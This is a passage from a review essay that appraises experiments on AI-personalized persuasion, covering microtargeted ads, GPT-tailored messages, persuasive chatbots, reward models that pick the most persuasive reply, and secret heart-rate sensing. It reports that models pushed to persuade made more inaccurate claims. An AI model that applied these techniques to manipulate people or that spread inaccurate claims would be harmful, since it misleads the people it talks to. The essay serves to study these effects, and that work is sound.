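Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small but argue that they matter at scale. They simulated 100,000 people and estimated that moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more of them. However, they counted a person as persuaded when that person's rating of the advertisement passed 3, the middle of the scale. The rating measures perceived persuasiveness, not a change of mind, so the 2,490 isn't comparable to the margin in a close election.

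*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by members of the same team, tested whether a warning could protect people. Participants came from the top and bottom 30 percent for openness. Each person saw five advertisements that did not suit their personality and ten that did. Five of the matching advertisements came with a pop-up, which in the later two studies said that the advertisement seemed to be "written in a style tailored to appeal to you". These were again real Facebook advertisements that no AI had written or altered, so this was microtargeting, not personalization. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

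| Study | Participants | Mismatched | Matched | Matched, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 666 | 2.47 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Second | 432 | 2.59 | 2.74 | 2.71 |
| Third | 669 | 2.65 | 2.84 | 2.76 |

Matching raised scores by 0.15 to 0.21 points, or roughly 4 to 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The warning barely reduced this effect. The reduction was statistically significant only in the third study, and the researchers consider even that one too small to matter. They suggest that some people may have taken the pop-up as confirmation that the advertisement was right for them. The warning may also not have seemed alarming, because participants knew that their personality information came from surveys they had agreed to take.

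Simchon and colleagues defend the use of perceived-persuasiveness ratings by citing a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. Carrella and colleagues also describe the main objection, which is that an advertisement with a higher average rating does not necessarily persuade more people, even though the people within an audience who call it persuasive may well be the ones it persuades. They answer with research on anti-vaping advertisements, in which higher initial ratings predicted that participants would be less drawn to vaping later. The objection is especially strong for personality matching, because people may enjoy an advertisement in their own style without becoming more inclined to agree with it.

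A larger set of experiments from 2024 measured more than ratings. It had seven parts and 1,788 participants in total, and used texts written by GPT-3 and by versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. In the first two parts, people compared iPhone advertisements written for opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". They tended to prefer the version that suited their own openness, conscientiousness or extraversion, but agreeableness made no difference. Telling them that an AI had written the advertisements and tailored them to different personalities did not significantly change these results.

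The third experiment added political speeches about climate change, each appealing to a different moral value. Participants divided 100 points among the five speeches according to how persuasive they found them. People who cared more about loyalty, fairness or authority gave more points to the speech built on that value, but care and purity showed no such pattern. The experiment also tailored messages encouraging exercise to whether people focus on achieving good outcomes or avoiding bad ones, but matching the message to the reader's focus had no significant effect.

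The researchers then showed participants several iPhone advertisements, one at a time, and asked how much they would pay for the phone. For the advertisement aimed at extraverts, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted offered about $33 more. In a stricter test, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone advertisement and one climate speech. They still rated matching messages as more effective, but matching no longer significantly affected how much they would pay for the phone or donate to the politician.

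Only the last of the seven experiments included generic messages. ChatGPT wrote advertisements for a weekend in Rome and for Nike sneakers, tailored to each participant's most distinctive trait on a personality test taken months earlier. People whose first Rome advertisement was tailored rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than people whose first one was generic, and said they would spend $117 more on the trip. When the same people judged both versions, the difference in spending was $58. For the sneakers, tailoring made no significant difference to ratings or spending.

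Across the seven experiments, 20 of the 33 effects tested were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. That is good evidence that people prefer messages that suit their personality to messages that don't. The experiments compared tailored messages with generic ones for only two consumer products, and tailoring clearly helped with one of them. They didn't compare any of the political messages with a generic version. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) therefore goes beyond the evidence when it describes these experiments as showing that personalized messages consistently beat generic ones.

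The generic messages were also a weaker baseline than those in the policy experiments. For the trip to Rome, researchers asked ChatGPT only to write a short advertisement, and each participant saw one of five results at random. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 that it was an expert in political persuasion and should be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring has less room to improve on a message written to those instructions.

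### When tailoring displaces the argument

Xu and colleagues examined more closely how tailoring can weaken a message. In their first study, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote Chinese-language messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination for people high or low in openness or conscientiousness. The 189 participants in the analysis compared the two versions of each message. Matching had an effect in only one of the four combinations of topic and trait, where conscientious people preferred the vaccination message written for them.

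The texts suggest why there were no others. The smartwatch advertisement for people low in openness mentioned health data, calls and payments. The one for people high in openness called the watch "a creative extension of your individuality" and gave much less space to what it could do. Participants as a whole preferred the practical version. GPT-4's picture of open-minded people was reasonable, but its advertisement for them left out the main reasons for buying a smartwatch.

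For the second study, the researchers put the product's main features into the prompt and let GPT-4 vary only the style. Matching effects then appeared for several traits and topics. In a third study, participants also had expectations about each topic that were unrelated to their own personality. They generally preferred an extraverted style for a music festival and an agreeable one for a charity appeal. A campaign that advertised a festival to introverts in a quiet, reserved style would match their personality but probably weaken its message.

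This could partly explain why GPT-4's tailored messages about NATO and China did so much worse than its generic ones. If GPT-4 swapped its strongest arguments for ones that seemed to suit the reader, even a well-chosen substitute could have been weaker. Keeping the content fixed should prevent that loss, but it doesn't guarantee a gain. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, GPT-4 kept the same core arguments and varied the presentation, and the tailored messages still did no better than generic ones. Xu and colleagues compared tailored versions with each other, so their results don't show whether a message with fixed content and a matching style would beat a generic one.

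Tailoring messages using what people have written, instead of a questionnaire, has given similarly uneven results. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2, a model Meta released in 2023, reply to toxic comments in political communities on Reddit. They tried 36 set-ups. Some gave the model the preceding comments in the discussion, ten earlier posts by the same user, or a summary of the user's style and interests based on twenty posts. Others trained the model further on Reddit conversations or on examples of good replies.

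People recruited online then rated the replies. They found replies from a few simple set-ups that combined the discussion with the user's history more persuasive than generic replies, but they rated many other set-ups no better and some worse. Cima and colleagues did not test whether the people who wrote the toxic comments changed their behaviour, but they cite a field experiment that did. In that experiment, replies adapted to the hateful post could make users more toxic, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts.

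### Newer models and real money

Researchers have rarely used newer models to repeat the comparison between tailored and generic text. According to *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), most studies of persuasion by language models use the same message for everybody, so an average across all the studies is little evidence about tailoring.

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, one of tailored advertisements from an older model and one of untailored advertisements from newer models. In the first, 400 Americans saw advertisements for a fictional phone, written by either GPT-3.5 or humans. Each was aimed at people high in openness or people high in neuroticism, and there was no generic version. People high in openness rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 after seeing GPT-3.5's advertisement for them, compared with 3.71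 from other people. People high in neuroticism did not respond better than others to the advertisements aimed at them. On average, they said they were slightly less likely to buy the phone, though this difference could be due to chance. When participants saw all four advertisements together, 51 percent chose one by GPT-3.5 and 49 percent chose one by a human.

In the second study, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 wrote advertisements for the same phone without any information about the reader. The advertisements used general persuasion techniques, such as expert endorsement or popularity, and an image generator supplied the pictures. Of 800 people, 59 percent preferred the AI advertisement to a human one that used the same technique. The gap was widest for expert endorsement, at 63 to 37 percent, and nearly disappeared for claims that the offer was about to run out.

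The two studies differ in too many ways to show that general techniques work better than tailoring. The second used newer models and AI-generated pictures, and a researcher picked the most appealing of the AI advertisements. That study does show that AI advertisements made without any personal data can be more appealing than human ones. Nobody in either study had to spend anything, and preferring one advertisement to another does not mean a person would buy the product.

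In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) gave participants a 10-cent bonus. Participants could keep it or divide some or all of it among six cancer charities, and the researchers passed the donations on. Each charity had a short social media post, written either by humans or by GPT-4.5. This OpenAI model, from 2025, is the newest to write tailored text in any of these experiments. The posts were generic, tailored to the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to a very different kind of person. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

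In the first study, with 658 Americans, tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones, and posts tailored to the wrong person raised less. In the second, with 642, each tailored post received an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic posts and 11.0 percent for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over generic posts was statistically significant, at about a quarter of a cent per post. Because all six posts appeared on one page and shared a fixed budget, a donation to one charity usually left less for the others. The experiment therefore shows how people divided their money between appeals but doesn't show that tailoring makes them more generous.

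Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked better in the second study because the human writers were different. In the first, students and graduates with training in behavioural science wrote for a wide range of people. In the second, ordinary Americans wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. But both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts, so the change of writers can't explain any improvement in how well tailoring worked for those. There was no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring affected donations, so it remains unclear whether GPT-4.5's tailoring helped only sometimes or whether one of the two results was partly due to chance.

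The ratings give clearer evidence about mistakes in tailoring. In the second study, people rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts almost identically for persuasiveness, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7, but rated its wrongly tailored posts 4.55. Wrong tailoring did not lower the ratings of human-written posts, perhaps because the human writers adapted their text less. The wrongly tailored posts got age, politics and religion all wrong at once, and real errors about a donor would usually be milder. Still, Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers who doubt their data to send everyone a generic appeal.

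## Chatbots that are given facts about the user

Unlike a letter, a chatbot can respond to an objection and try another argument. Personal information might therefore help more in a conversation, where the model has several turns to use it, or it might help less, because people reveal their views anyway as they argue.

### Three ways to personalize a conversation

The largest test of this is the study behind the 0.43-point gain cited earlier, which Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* in December 2025. In three experiments, UK adults talked about politics with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 positions. The experiments involved 42,357 people, but the researchers count 76,977 participants because many people took part more than once. Conversations ran two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average.

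The simplest way to personalize the chatbots was to include in the prompt the person's starting opinion, as a number from 0 to 100, and their written explanation of it. A chatbot arguing for a tram line might be given a resident's rating of 30 and her explanation that she dreaded two years of roadworks.

Another method was fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on selected examples. The researchers chose about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment and trained open models (which anyone can download and modify) to imitate them. In about half of the examples, the model also saw facts about the participant. These covered the opinion and the explanation, as well as age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to the participant.

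The most elaborate method used a reward model, a second AI model that scores the chatbot's possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score. In a random half of the conversations, the reward model was also given the personal facts, so it could score replies by how persuasive they were likely to be to that person.

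Across the three methods, the researchers made 11 comparisons between personalized and non-personalized conversations. The estimated gains from personalization ranged from −0.20 to 0.94 percentage points (pp), and four were statistically significant. The average gain, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, was 0.43 pp (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). Non-personalized conversations moved people by 8.5 pp, so personal information made the chatbots about 5 percent more persuasive.

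None of the methods clearly beat the others. In the first experiment, which personalized only through the prompt, the estimated gains were −0.06, 0.06 and 0.62 percentage points. The estimate for fine-tuning without a reward model was 0.02 points. The highest estimates, 0.89 and 0.94 points, came from open models with a personalized reward model, but each has a margin of error of almost 0.9 points. One of the least precise estimates, a gain of 0.78 points for commercial models with a personalized reward model, is compatible with a true gain of around 2 points.

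### What raised persuasion more

The same experiments varied how the models were trained, what instructions they got and whether people talked to them. The table shows how persuasive the AI was without each change and how much the change added.

| Change | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 pp | 8.5 pp |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 pp | 9.8 pp |
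| Training with ten times the compute (projection) | 1.59 pp | 10.6 pp |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 pp | 8.3 pp |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4o | 2.94 pp | 6.1 pp |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 pp | about 8.8 pp |
| Conversation instead of a written message, GPT-4.5 | 3.60 pp | 6.9 pp |

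Here, people who talked to a model changed their views considerably more than people who read a 200-word message by the same model. Argyle and colleagues, in their smaller experiments, had found no clear advantage for conversation.

The figure for compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, comes from a line fitted through 17 models of very different sizes. Among commercial models alone, there was no reliable trend. GPT-4o's March 2025 version was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which are probably much larger. It was also 3.50 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version, which is thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. OpenAI's update therefore changed persuasiveness about eight times as much as personal information did.

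A reward model can also make up for a chatbot's small size. Hackenburg and colleagues used one to raise the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 to 9 percentage points. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a campaign or propagandist would not need access to the largest models.

The researchers also randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The most basic was simply to be as persuasive as possible. The instruction to focus on facts and evidence worked best. Two others asked the model to adapt to the person but provided no data about them. In deep canvassing, the model draws out the person's views at length before arguing, and in moral reframing, it connects the position to the person's core values. Deep canvassing was 1.53 pp less persuasive than the basic instruction, and moral reframing was 0.78 pp less. Both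 techniques come from research on human persuaders, and people may find them less convincing from an AI. The results are still some evidence against the idea that a chatbot persuades by finding the right approach for each individual.

### Counting the claims in a conversation

Because the information instruction had done so well, the researchers measured information density by having GPT-4o extract every checkable statement from the conversations. These would include "The line will carry 40,000 passengers a day" but not "our city deserves better." Professional fact-checkers counted the claims in a sample of 198 messages, and their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

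Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight instructions and found that each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a 0.30 percentage point increase in persuasion. On that estimate, two more claims would increase persuasion by more than all the information the models had about the user. Reward models also made open models use more claims, although nobody had set them up to favour information. Overall, information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

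The figure of 0.30 is an average, and the gain per claim varied widely. In the second conversation of the first experiment, GPT-4o made about 8 claims with the information instruction and 1.6 with the basic one, and was 2.65 pp more persuasive, a gain of 0.41 pp per additional claim. In the third experiment, the averages were 21.8 and 4.3 claims, and the gain was 2.81 pp, or 0.16 pp per additional claim. Conversations with many more claims were hardly any more persuasive, so the effect of a hundred claims can't be estimated by multiplying 0.30 by 100.

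The type of claim seems to matter too. One instruction told the models to show that other people agreed with the position. In the third experiment, this instruction produced almost 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the basic instruction, but was 0.91 percentage points less persuasive. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, so conversations with more claims may also have differed in other ways, such as having better arguments.

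When the models made more claims, they also made more false ones. A second model with access to web search rated the accuracy of each of the 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and 81 percent scored above 50. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the information instruction, 62 percent of its claims scored above 50, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. Reward modelling made open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

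The false claims don't appear to have made the models more persuasive. A large open model told to use made-up information made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive than when it was given the ordinary information instruction. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims had no additional effect on persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The models may make inaccurate claims because they run out of accurate ones when they try to produce so many.

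To estimate what a persuasive model could do, the researchers used machine learning to pick out the conversations whose combination of model, training, instruction and personalization should work best. These conversations moved people by 15.9 percentage points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and moved people who started out opposed by 26.1 points. They contained 22.5 claims on average, four times the usual number. Of these claims, 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

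The number of claims in each conversation is different from volume, which is the number of conversations. Suppose the tram campaign's chatbot talks to 1,000 residents, makes five claims to each and moves them by 8 pp on average, a total of 8,000 person-points. If it made 15 claims to each resident, and each extra claim really added 0.30 pp, the effect per exposure would rise to 11 pp and the total to 11,000, but the campaign would still have held 1,000 conversations. If it held the five-claim conversation with 2,000 residents, the total would be 16,000.

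### Expert persuaders and a slower AI

If AI's advantage comes from making many claims, limiting how much it can write should remove most of that advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, as part of a contest between people and AI. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, followed the information instruction. Human persuaders used the same chat platform, and the people they tried to persuade were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

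The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinions on UK policy, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

| Persuader | Effect |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 pp |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 pp |
| AI limited to human speed and length | about 9.7 pp |
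| AI without limits | about 13 pp |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They then made about 54 percent more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

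The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 percentage points to 0.0 (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. People also rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much.

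With 25 fewer claims, the AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive, or about 0.17 pp per claim. That is close to the 0.16 in the third experiment of the earlier study, where conversations were also dense with claims. But the limits changed both the speed and the length of messages, so the number of claims may not explain the whole difference. Although coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI, the reported increase implies that they made only four or five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many. People can evidently persuade just as well with fewer claims, though no human in the study matched the AI without the limits.

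The AI was also better at persuading people to give money. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, which was told to explain what a donation achieves, increased them by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same political issues again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

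### Debates with and without personal data

People often cite a smaller experiment as evidence that personal data makes chatbots much more persuasive. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people held ten-minute online debates with either another person or GPT-4, on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued for an assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation, and GPT-4 was told to use these facts to build more convincing arguments. Each of the four combinations had 150 debates.

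Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers then estimated the odds that someone would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

| Comparison | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with data, against human without data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | below 0.01 |
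| GPT-4 without data, against human without data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 0.30 |
| Human with data, against human without data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4 with data, against GPT-4 without data | +48.7% | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.07 |

The 81.2 percent figure became the headline result, along with its equivalent, 64.4 percent. Odds of 1.812 to 1 mean that when GPT-4 with personal data and a human opponent were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. This does not mean that 64 percent of people changed their minds. The comparison also changes two things at once, replacing the human opponent with an AI and giving it personal data.

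Only the last row isolates the effect of giving GPT-4 personal data. The original article reported a p-value of 0.04 for this comparison and concluded that GPT-4 with data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attributed that p-value to a calculation error and corrected it to 0.07. The corrected article says that the comparison can't establish a benefit from personalization. The confidence interval runs from a slight loss to more than double the odds, so the experiment is compatible with a large gain, a gain as small as the one in the UK experiments, or no gain.

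The same data did not make human opponents measurably more persuasive, and it is unclear how GPT-4 used it. Salvi and colleagues found hardly any difference between GPT-4's arguments with and without personal data on features such as length, emotional tone and analytical language. Such a comparison could miss a well-chosen example or a change of argument.

The debate format also makes the result hard to transfer to an ordinary chatbot. Participants were defending a side, and in three of the four groups they tended to end up more convinced of it. The exception was the group that debated GPT-4 with personal data. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences in each stage of the debate, too few to present many facts. If personal data helps more when a model has little room for information, the effect would likely appear in a format like this, but the experiment was too small to tell whether it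 did.

### Moral values, memory and heartbeats

Besides basic facts like age, party and a stated opinion, researchers have tried adapting conversations to people's moral values, life circumstances and heart rate. Some measured whether people changed their minds, and others looked at how people felt about the chatbot and whether they took its advice.

Personal conversations are among the best-established ways of reducing prejudice, but people skilled at them are in short supply. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-4o talk individually with Americans about transgender rights and try to connect the issue to each person's own moral values. Participants' support for transgender rights rose significantly.

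The control group had no such conversation, so the increase is the effect of the whole conversation, and it is unclear how much the moral tailoring contributed. In the UK experiments, conversations that used moral reframing moved people by roughly 7.6 pp compared with no persuasive conversation, less than the 8.3 pp achieved with the basic instruction. Those experiments used different topics and models, so moral tailoring may have done better on transgender rights, but testing this would require a comparison with an untailored chatbot.

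*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) compared personalized chatbots with an ordinary one, but did not measure opinions on any issue. In this Google DeepMind study, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had a summary of each person's answers to a long survey about their personality, life events, habits and hobbies. Another group's had summaries of the previous days' conversations, much like the memory in commercial chatbots. The control group's chatbot started afresh every day.

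People noticed the personalization, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot, find it more competent or rate it as more useful. All three ratings rose from day to day in every group, including the control group. On the first day, people in both personalized groups were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice. The chatbot with memory had no stored information about them yet, so its instructions to personalize, rather than any personal information, may have caused the difference. The gap had narrowed considerably by the fifth day.

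A few results favoured the chatbot with memory. The rate at which people disclosed personal details grew faster with it, though they didn't report being more open. In a final task, they accepted more of its plausible suggestions than the control group did, but no more of its impossible ones. These findings were exploratory, and with so many comparisons some would probably turn up by chance. They could matter for persuasion indirectly, if a chatbot that remembers people gets them to reveal more or come back more often. Dropout rates were similar in all three groups, so the study gives no sign that memory brings people back more often, although payment gave everyone a reason to stay.

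The most intimate data were heart rate and pupil size, which a virtual reality headset measured in the experiment reported in *Sensed but Not Told*. In the experiment, 24 people each had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements after every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone. The headset looked the same in all four conversations, and participants learned about the sensing only after the second one.

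In this study, while the sensing was secret, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. Across all four conversations, people's attitudes shifted 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's position on a seven-point scale with sensing than without it. That is equivalent to 9.5 points on a 0–100 scale, about 22 times the gain from personal information in the UK experiments. People moved towards the chatbot's side in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing and 12 of 46 without it.

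With so few participants, the true shift could be anywhere between 0.06 and 1.07 points, and the body signals may not have caused it. Turning the sensing off also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. The chatbot also asked questions more often without sensing, when 92 percent of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 68 percent with sensing. A chatbot that makes statements may persuade better than one that keeps asking questions. Giving the model the same instructions with another person's heartbeat data, a version of false targeting, could separate these explanations.

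Once people knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot as less persuasive, and sensing's advantage in those ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. There was no corresponding drop in how far their opinions moved. The disclosure always came partway through the conversations, so fatigue or familiarity could have affected the later ratings. One participant called the chatbot's points "quite valid" but said that it had not changed their mind because their opinion was already very strong.

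## How the personalization results have been interpreted

Researchers have drawn two conclusions from these experiments. One is that personalization hardly matters. Hackenburg and colleagues expect the persuasive power of near-future AI to come mainly from training and prompting that help models use information, and less from personalization. The other is that nobody has tested personalization properly, because the experiments relied on crude facts about participants or weak tailoring. Salvi and colleagues, for example, think that using personality traits, moral values or better prompts would probably make personalization more effective. Both conclusions fit part of the evidence, and choosing between them depends largely on how each experiment was designed.

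### The exchange in PNAS

The two sides argued openly in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in October 2024. Jacob Teeny of Northwestern University and Sandra Matz of Columbia University wrote a letter responding to the GPT-4 experiment that Hackenburg and Margetts had published there four months earlier. They argued that researchers should ask when AI can enhance personalized persuasion, not whether it can. Their own evidence came from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), published earlier that year, which reported the seven experiments with 1,788 participants in which people tended to prefer messages that suited their personality.

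According to Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Teeny and Matz objected that GPT-4 had not tailored its messages enough and had worked from "simple sociodemographics" instead of "rich psychological characteristics". They thought a null result, meaning no detectable gain, was to be expected under those conditions.

Hackenburg and Margetts replied that they had concluded only that tailoring with current models is not guaranteed to help and may take richer data and more complex methods than many people assumed, not that personalization doesn't work. They accepted the first objection, since their own data showed only slight signs that readers felt the messages were meant for people like them. They called the second "puzzling" because party, race, age and gender strongly shape political attitudes, and campaigns have this information but generally don't have voters' psychological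 profiles.

Weak tailoring can't fully explain the result, though. Messages tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones, which would not have happened if GPT-4 had barely adapted its text.

Hackenburg and Margetts had suggested, among other improvements, fine-tuning models for personalization, and they thought personalization might help more in a conversation than in a single message. The later UK experiments did both, and the average gain from personalization was still only 0.43 percentage points.

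In those experiments, the reward model chose only among replies that the chatbot had drafted under a single instruction, such as to use facts or to tell stories. It could not pick statistics for one person and a personal story for another, as a skilled human persuader might. Hackenburg and colleagues say that choosing across instructions would probably make reward models more persuasive. It is not yet known whether it would also make personal data more useful.

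### Can the null and the gain both be right?

The 2024 experiment estimated that personalization reduced persuasion by 1.37 percentage points and the 2025 experiments estimated that it increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, but these results don't contradict each other.

The 2024 paper gives no confidence interval for the average difference, but the p-value allows an approximation. If the estimate follows a bell curve, a p-value of 0.226 means that it lies about 1.21 standard errors from zero. Then

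*standard error ≈ 1.37 / 1.21 ≈ 1.13 pp*

*95 percent interval ≈ −1.37 ± 1.96 × 1.13 ≈ −3.59 to +0.85 pp*

This interval contains the 2025 estimate of 0.43 pp. The gap between the two estimates is 1.80 pp, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The 2025 estimate is about ten times as precise as the 2024 one. Weighting both by their precision gives an average of 0.41 pp, so the 2024 result adds almost nothing to what the 2025 result shows about the average gain.

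The agreement holds only for the averages. On sanctions against China, tailored messages were 4.65 pp less persuasive than generic ones, with a p-value below 0.001. By the same approximation, even the favourable end of the confidence interval is a loss of more than 1.8 points. The 2024 average covers four issues, while the 2025 average covers hundreds. Tailoring could produce a small average gain across political issues and still clearly backfire on some of them, and a study of four issues could easily include a disproportionate number of those.

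The calculation also does not show that personalization adds 0.43 percentage points to the effect of written messages. The two projects used different models, countries and formats, and the true gain for written messages could well be zero or negative.

### What "non-personalized" means

The choice of comparison can reverse a result even within one experiment. In a 2024 study, GPT-4's tailored messages were on average more persuasive than messages tailored to someone else but less persuasive than generic ones. Only the comparison with generic messages is relevant to a campaign deciding whether to tailor.

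The comparison used is often unclear from a paper's abstract. Matz and colleagues report that personalized messages had more influence than "non-personalized messages", but in six of their seven experiments the comparison was with messages that suited other people. Simchon and colleagues report that advertisements tailored to personality were more effective than "nonpersonalized ads", but they did not test any generic advertisements. Readers who take "non-personalized" to mean generic will misunderstand these results.

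Other researchers have misread the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues in a similar way. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, call personalization "a decisive factor" and cite the increase of 81.2 percent in the odds of persuasion. That figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without any. Dalmiere and colleagues mention the human at first, but when they use the figure again to plan their sample size, they describe it as an increase in "the probability of persuasion with personalization". This wording leaves out the human comparison and changes odds to probability. Starting from an even chance, an 81.2 percent increase in the odds raises the probability from 50 to 64.4 percent, an increase of less than a third.

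The comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal data isolates the effect of personalization, and the difference is not statistically significant after the correction of September 2026. Before the correction, Caffier and colleagues listed the experiment among those in which tailored text did better than generic text. Meguellati and colleagues write that GPT-4 with personal data won "roughly two-thirds of trials", but the 64.4 percent figure excludes cases in which GPT-4 and the human were equally persuasive.

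The experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues gives little support to their claim. They had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. All the AI texts were personalized, and a control group read neutral ones. GPT-4's personalized texts changed attitudes no more than the neutral texts did, so personalization evidently didn't guarantee an effect. The experiment can't show whether personalization helped, hurt or made no difference, because it didn't include a generic GPT-4 text.

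People who think personalization is powerful also can't easily cite all of this evidence together. Teeny and Matz argue that demographics are too crude for tailoring. If they are right, a large gain from personalization in the debate experiment would be surprising, because GPT-4 had only five demographic facts and the person's political affiliation.

### Ratings, money and votes

Simchon and colleagues estimate that personality matching would persuade 2,490 more people per 100,000, the most striking figure in its favour. By the same method, going from the worst match to the best would persuade 11,405 more per 100,000.

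These numbers count people whose rating of an advertisement is above 3, the middle of the scale, and a very small change in the average can move many people past that point. If ratings follow a bell curve centred near 3, raising all of them by 0.06 standard deviations moves roughly 2,500 people in 100,000 above 3, most of them from just under it to just over it. If the cutoff were one standard deviation higher, the same change would lead to only about 1,500 people in 100,000 being counted as persuaded.

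Reading the 2,490 as votes would also make matching implausibly powerful. In 2016, Coppock and colleagues measured an effect of 0.7 percentage points from showing people an advertisement. Adjusting the advertisement's style would have to matter more than three times as much as showing it.

Ratings still carry some information. In the two charity studies by Caffier and colleagues, people gave more money to the posts they rated as more persuasive, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.38. But ratings can miss an effect as well as exaggerate one. In the second study, tailoring raised donations and slightly increased likes across human and AI posts combined, but it did not significantly raise the persuasiveness ratings of either human or AI posts.

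*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* uses measures of behaviour, intentions or attitudes wherever a study has them. It warns that people may overstate how effective a message is because they want to give an acceptable answer or because the situation is hypothetical.

### Psychological data and what campaigns know

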